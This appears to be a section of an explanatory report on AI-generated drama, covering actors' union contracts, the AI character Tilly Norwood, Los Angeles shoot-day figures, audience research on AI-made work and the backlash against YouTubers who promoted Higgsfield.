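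Crabtree-Ireland argued that the uncertainty helps actors, because a studio can't know how an arbitrator will rule. He also expects the negotiations to take about a month, roughly twice the 14 days in which Higgsfield says it generated *Hell Grind*. A delay of that length would only be an inconvenience for a conventional film with a year of work ahead.

### Productions outside the contracts

A technology company that makes a film and releases it on its own website is bound by union terms only if it has signed a union contract. Studios that have signed are still covered when they make programmes for the internet, but they can use a separate agreement that leaves pay open to negotiation and omits some of the normal terms, according to the Association of Talent Agents. The agreement also covers studio-produced vertical dramas, which have very short episodes made for phones. If studios start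 making these dramas more than experimentally, the union can ask for talks on better terms and, if the talks fail, publish advice for performers.

SAG-AFTRA normally gets independent producers to sign its contracts by forbidding its members to work for those who haven't. This puts no pressure on the producer of a film like *Arena Zero*, which needed no actors, so Higgsfield would have had little reason to sign a contract for it.

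The union would have more influence if Higgsfield wanted to license a union member's face, though a licence with no acting involved might not count as work under those rules. It would also have more influence if Higgsfield made a series for a Hollywood studio, which would have to consider its own obligations. Higgsfield wants studios as customers, so it has a commercial reason to care about the contract even if it never signs it.

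### Tilly Norwood

Tilly Norwood is an AI-generated young woman whom Particle 6, a studio run by Eline van der Velden, introduced as an actress in 2025. Reports that talent agents were interested in representing the character made actors furious. *AI 'Actress' Tilly Norwood's First Movie Takes Place Inside the 'Tillyverse'* (Tomar, 2026) collects some of the reactions. Melissa Barrera, who starred in *Scream*, hoped that other actors would leave any agent who signed the character, and Emily Blunt called the idea "really, really scary". SAG-AFTRA responded that Norwood was a computer-generated character, not an actor, and that the software behind it was trained on performers' work without permission or payment.

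Van der Velden replied that Norwood was "a piece of art" and not a replacement for a human being. But a character can be somebody's creative work and still take a part that an actor would have played, as a cartoon mascot in an advertisement does. Presenting Norwood as an actress looking for roles made the threat to actors much more concrete. Nobody has suggested that the hero of *Arena Zero* might seek roles in other films, which may be partly why the pilot caused so much less anger.

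On 6 July 2026 Particle 6 announced Norwood's first feature film, *Misaligned*. It is a comedy-drama about a being with no body or real experiences, who lives in a digital world and starts wanting to become more human. Van der Velden called it "funny, chaotic and self-aware", according to ABC News' *AI-generated 'actress' Tilly Norwood making feature film debut in 'Misaligned'* (2026). *AI actor Tilly Norwood will debut in feature film Misaligned* (Morales, 2026) reported a widespread backlash from the industry.

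If a studio covered by the SAG-AFTRA contract were making *Misaligned*, the film might well pass the test. Its main character is artificial, which is one of the justifications Crabtree-Ireland expected producers to offer, and it is doubtful that the part is a "human role" at all. Norwood would be much harder to justify as a nurse in a hospital drama. The studio would have to explain what the character added that neither a live actor nor a licensed replica of one could. But if an actress supplied Norwood's voice, the character would no longer count as a Synthetic in either production.

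Particle 6 says that film, television and AI professionals are working together on *Misaligned*. Van der Velden said that AI could support this kind of film "only with substantial amounts of human craft, skill, judgement and time". Zholdaskali's position is similar, and it is probably true. But that is work for writers, directors and technicians, and the complaint came from actors.

### Has AI already reduced screen jobs?

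Film and television work has declined sharply, mostly before AI could make usable drama. FilmLA, which handles filming permits in Los Angeles, counts shoot days. A shoot day is one production filming on location for one day.

| Year | Shoot days in Los Angeles | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37,709 | – |
| 2022 | 36,792 | −2% |
| 2023 | 24,873 | −32% |
| 2024 | 23,480 | −6% |
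| 2025 | 19,694 | −16% |

Almost four-fifths of the fall between 2021 and 2025 had happened by the end of 2024, when AI video models still could not reliably keep a character's face the same from one shot to the next. Other causes explain the early part of the decline much better. Streaming services cut their spending after years of competing for subscribers, the 2023 strikes stopped most American production for months, and producers moved work to places with bigger tax breaks. Wildfires disrupted filming in Los Angeles in January 2025. Some of the lost shoot days moved elsewhere, so the figures overstate the fall across the industry.

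Writers have had a similar experience. The WGA counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42% fewer than in the season before, though the strike took up part of that period. In its summary of the 2026 contract, the guild attributes the job losses to "industry contraction" and does not mention AI in that context. The guild had just bargained over AI, so it would have had good reason to blame AI if it thought AI was the main cause.

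None of this rules out an effect since 2025, or an earlier one in particular trades. Image models were producing concept art by 2022, and software could clone voices well before it could generate a convincing scene. In late 2023 the consultancy CVL Economics surveyed 300 entertainment executives for a group of organisations that included the Animation Guild. Three-quarters said AI had already helped their division eliminate, reduce or merge jobs. The consultancy predicted that AI would disrupt about 118,500 jobs in American film, television and animation by 2026, or roughly one in five. The forecast relied on executives' expectations, the clients had an interest in the result, and "disrupt" included merging jobs as well as eliminating them.

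A better method is to compare jobs that AI can do with jobs it can't, at the same employers and over the same period, because a general slump would affect both. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen did this for the American economy in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using payroll records covering millions of workers. After allowing for changes at each employer, they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The losses were clearest in jobs such as software development and customer service, so the result can't simply be applied to film crews.

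The same method would be harder to use in film, where most people are freelancers who move from one production to the next. If work for storyboard artists fell by 40% while work for drivers fell by 30%, the ten-point difference would be a rough estimate of AI's effect. But it would miss the effect of productions like *Arena Zero*, which don't need drivers either, since nobody travels to film them. The comparison therefore detects less of AI's effect as AI replaces more of a shoot.

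AI drama could eventually create as many jobs as it removes, but only if producers make much more drama than they do now. If a conventional series took 50 days of work for each finished minute and an AI-generated one took five, producers would need to make ten times as many minutes to employ the same number of people. They could make that much, but viewers don't have ten times as many hours to watch it. The new jobs would also go to different people, such as a director in Almaty who is good with prompts rather than a make-up artist in Los Angeles.

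### Will people watch it?

Actors' jobs also depend on whether audiences care if the performers on screen are human. Surveys give actors some encouragement. Digiday's *YouTube's AI remix push exposes a looming reckoning for the creator economy* describes a test in which the polling company Ipsos and Syracuse University compared 20 advertisements for ten major brands, some made by people and some with AI. Of the participants, 38% found the human-made ones more creative and 46% found them more emotionally engaging. Neither figure is a majority, but the other participants may have seen no difference. A series also has to hold viewers for hours, rather than the half minute of an advertisement.

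Part of the preference for human work comes from believing a person made it. In 2023, the psychologist Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people AI-generated paintings, each randomly labelled as made by a human or by AI. People liked the same paintings more, and rated them more beautiful, profound and valuable, when the label said a human had made them. In a second experiment, the label's effect on liking varied with how much of a story people saw in a painting and how much effort they thought it had taken.

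If films work the same way, some of the criticism of *Arena Zero* and *Hell Grind* was a reaction to the label. Higgsfield advertised both as AI films, so almost everyone who judged them knew they were AI-generated. The company could measure the label's effect by showing the pilot to two randomly chosen groups and telling only one that it was AI-generated. The other group would have to believe it was watching ordinary computer animation, and Gadgetbyte Nepal's reviewer thought many viewers might.

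People don't always watch what they say they prefer. In China, AI-made short dramas have drawn huge numbers of plays on phones. *Seedance 2.5之后，AI视频战争换了战场* (AI价值官, 2026), a trade column with a promotional tone, reports that one such series passed 100 million plays in four days on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and that another, a fantasy about people seeking immortality, passed 1.1 billion in total.

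These numbers overstate how much people watched, because each episode counts separately and typically lasts only a minute or two. If the fantasy series had 80 episodes, 1.1 billion plays would equal fewer than 14 million complete viewings. That is still a very large audience, and probably the best sign so far that people will follow an AI-generated story past its first episode. But the format depends on fast plots and constant cliffhangers. Viewers who accept stiff acting for 90 seconds at a time may not accept it in an hour-long drama.

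High viewing figures do not prove that viewers like what they watch. Constantin (2026) reports in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* that YouTube removed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views in a campaign against low-effort AI video. YouTube is also testing surveys that ask viewers whether a video seems like AI slop, which suggests that it does not treat a view as a sign of approval.

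### The film-makers who promoted Higgsfield

In August 2026, the dispute reached people who teach filmmaking for a living. Fans turned on YouTubers, including Matti Haapoja and Sam Kolder, for promoting Higgsfield. The two had presented tools like it as the future of video production.

Neither Haapoja nor Kolder had labelled the videos as advertising. Other YouTubers had published apparent partnership offers, so fans concluded that the two had accepted similar ones. This remains unconfirmed, as neither the creators nor Higgsfield answered when The Verge asked whether the videos were paid partnerships. American rules require creators to disclose any payment for an endorsement, including free products. If Haapoja and Kolder had received nothing, they could have said so to answer at least the accusation of hidden advertising.

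It would not have removed the other objection. People who watch these channels want to learn to use a camera, and some hope to do it for a living. A recommendation from a film-maker they admire implies that the skill may soon be worth less. Higgsfield had already offended visual-effects artists in February with its deleted post about the jobs it had ended. Afterwards Alex Mashrabov wrote that supporting emerging creators "remains a core priority", in a message quoted in PiunikaWeb's *Higgsfield AI CEO speaks up after X account suspension* (2026).

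Viewers can react just as strongly when there is no sponsor and no film crew to replace. In the same month, fans of the science educator Hank Green suspected him of reading an AI-generated script because his video about human language included "I appreciate the pushback", a phrase common in chatbot replies. Cobb (2026) reports in *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* that Green denied this but admitted using AI for research, and that the admission brought a swift backlash and led many other creators and their business partners to reconsider their own use of AI.

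This suspicion also hurts people who don't use AI. Constantin reports that YouTube's campaign against AI slop has penalised some human creators who never show their faces, because their channels can look much like the automated ones.
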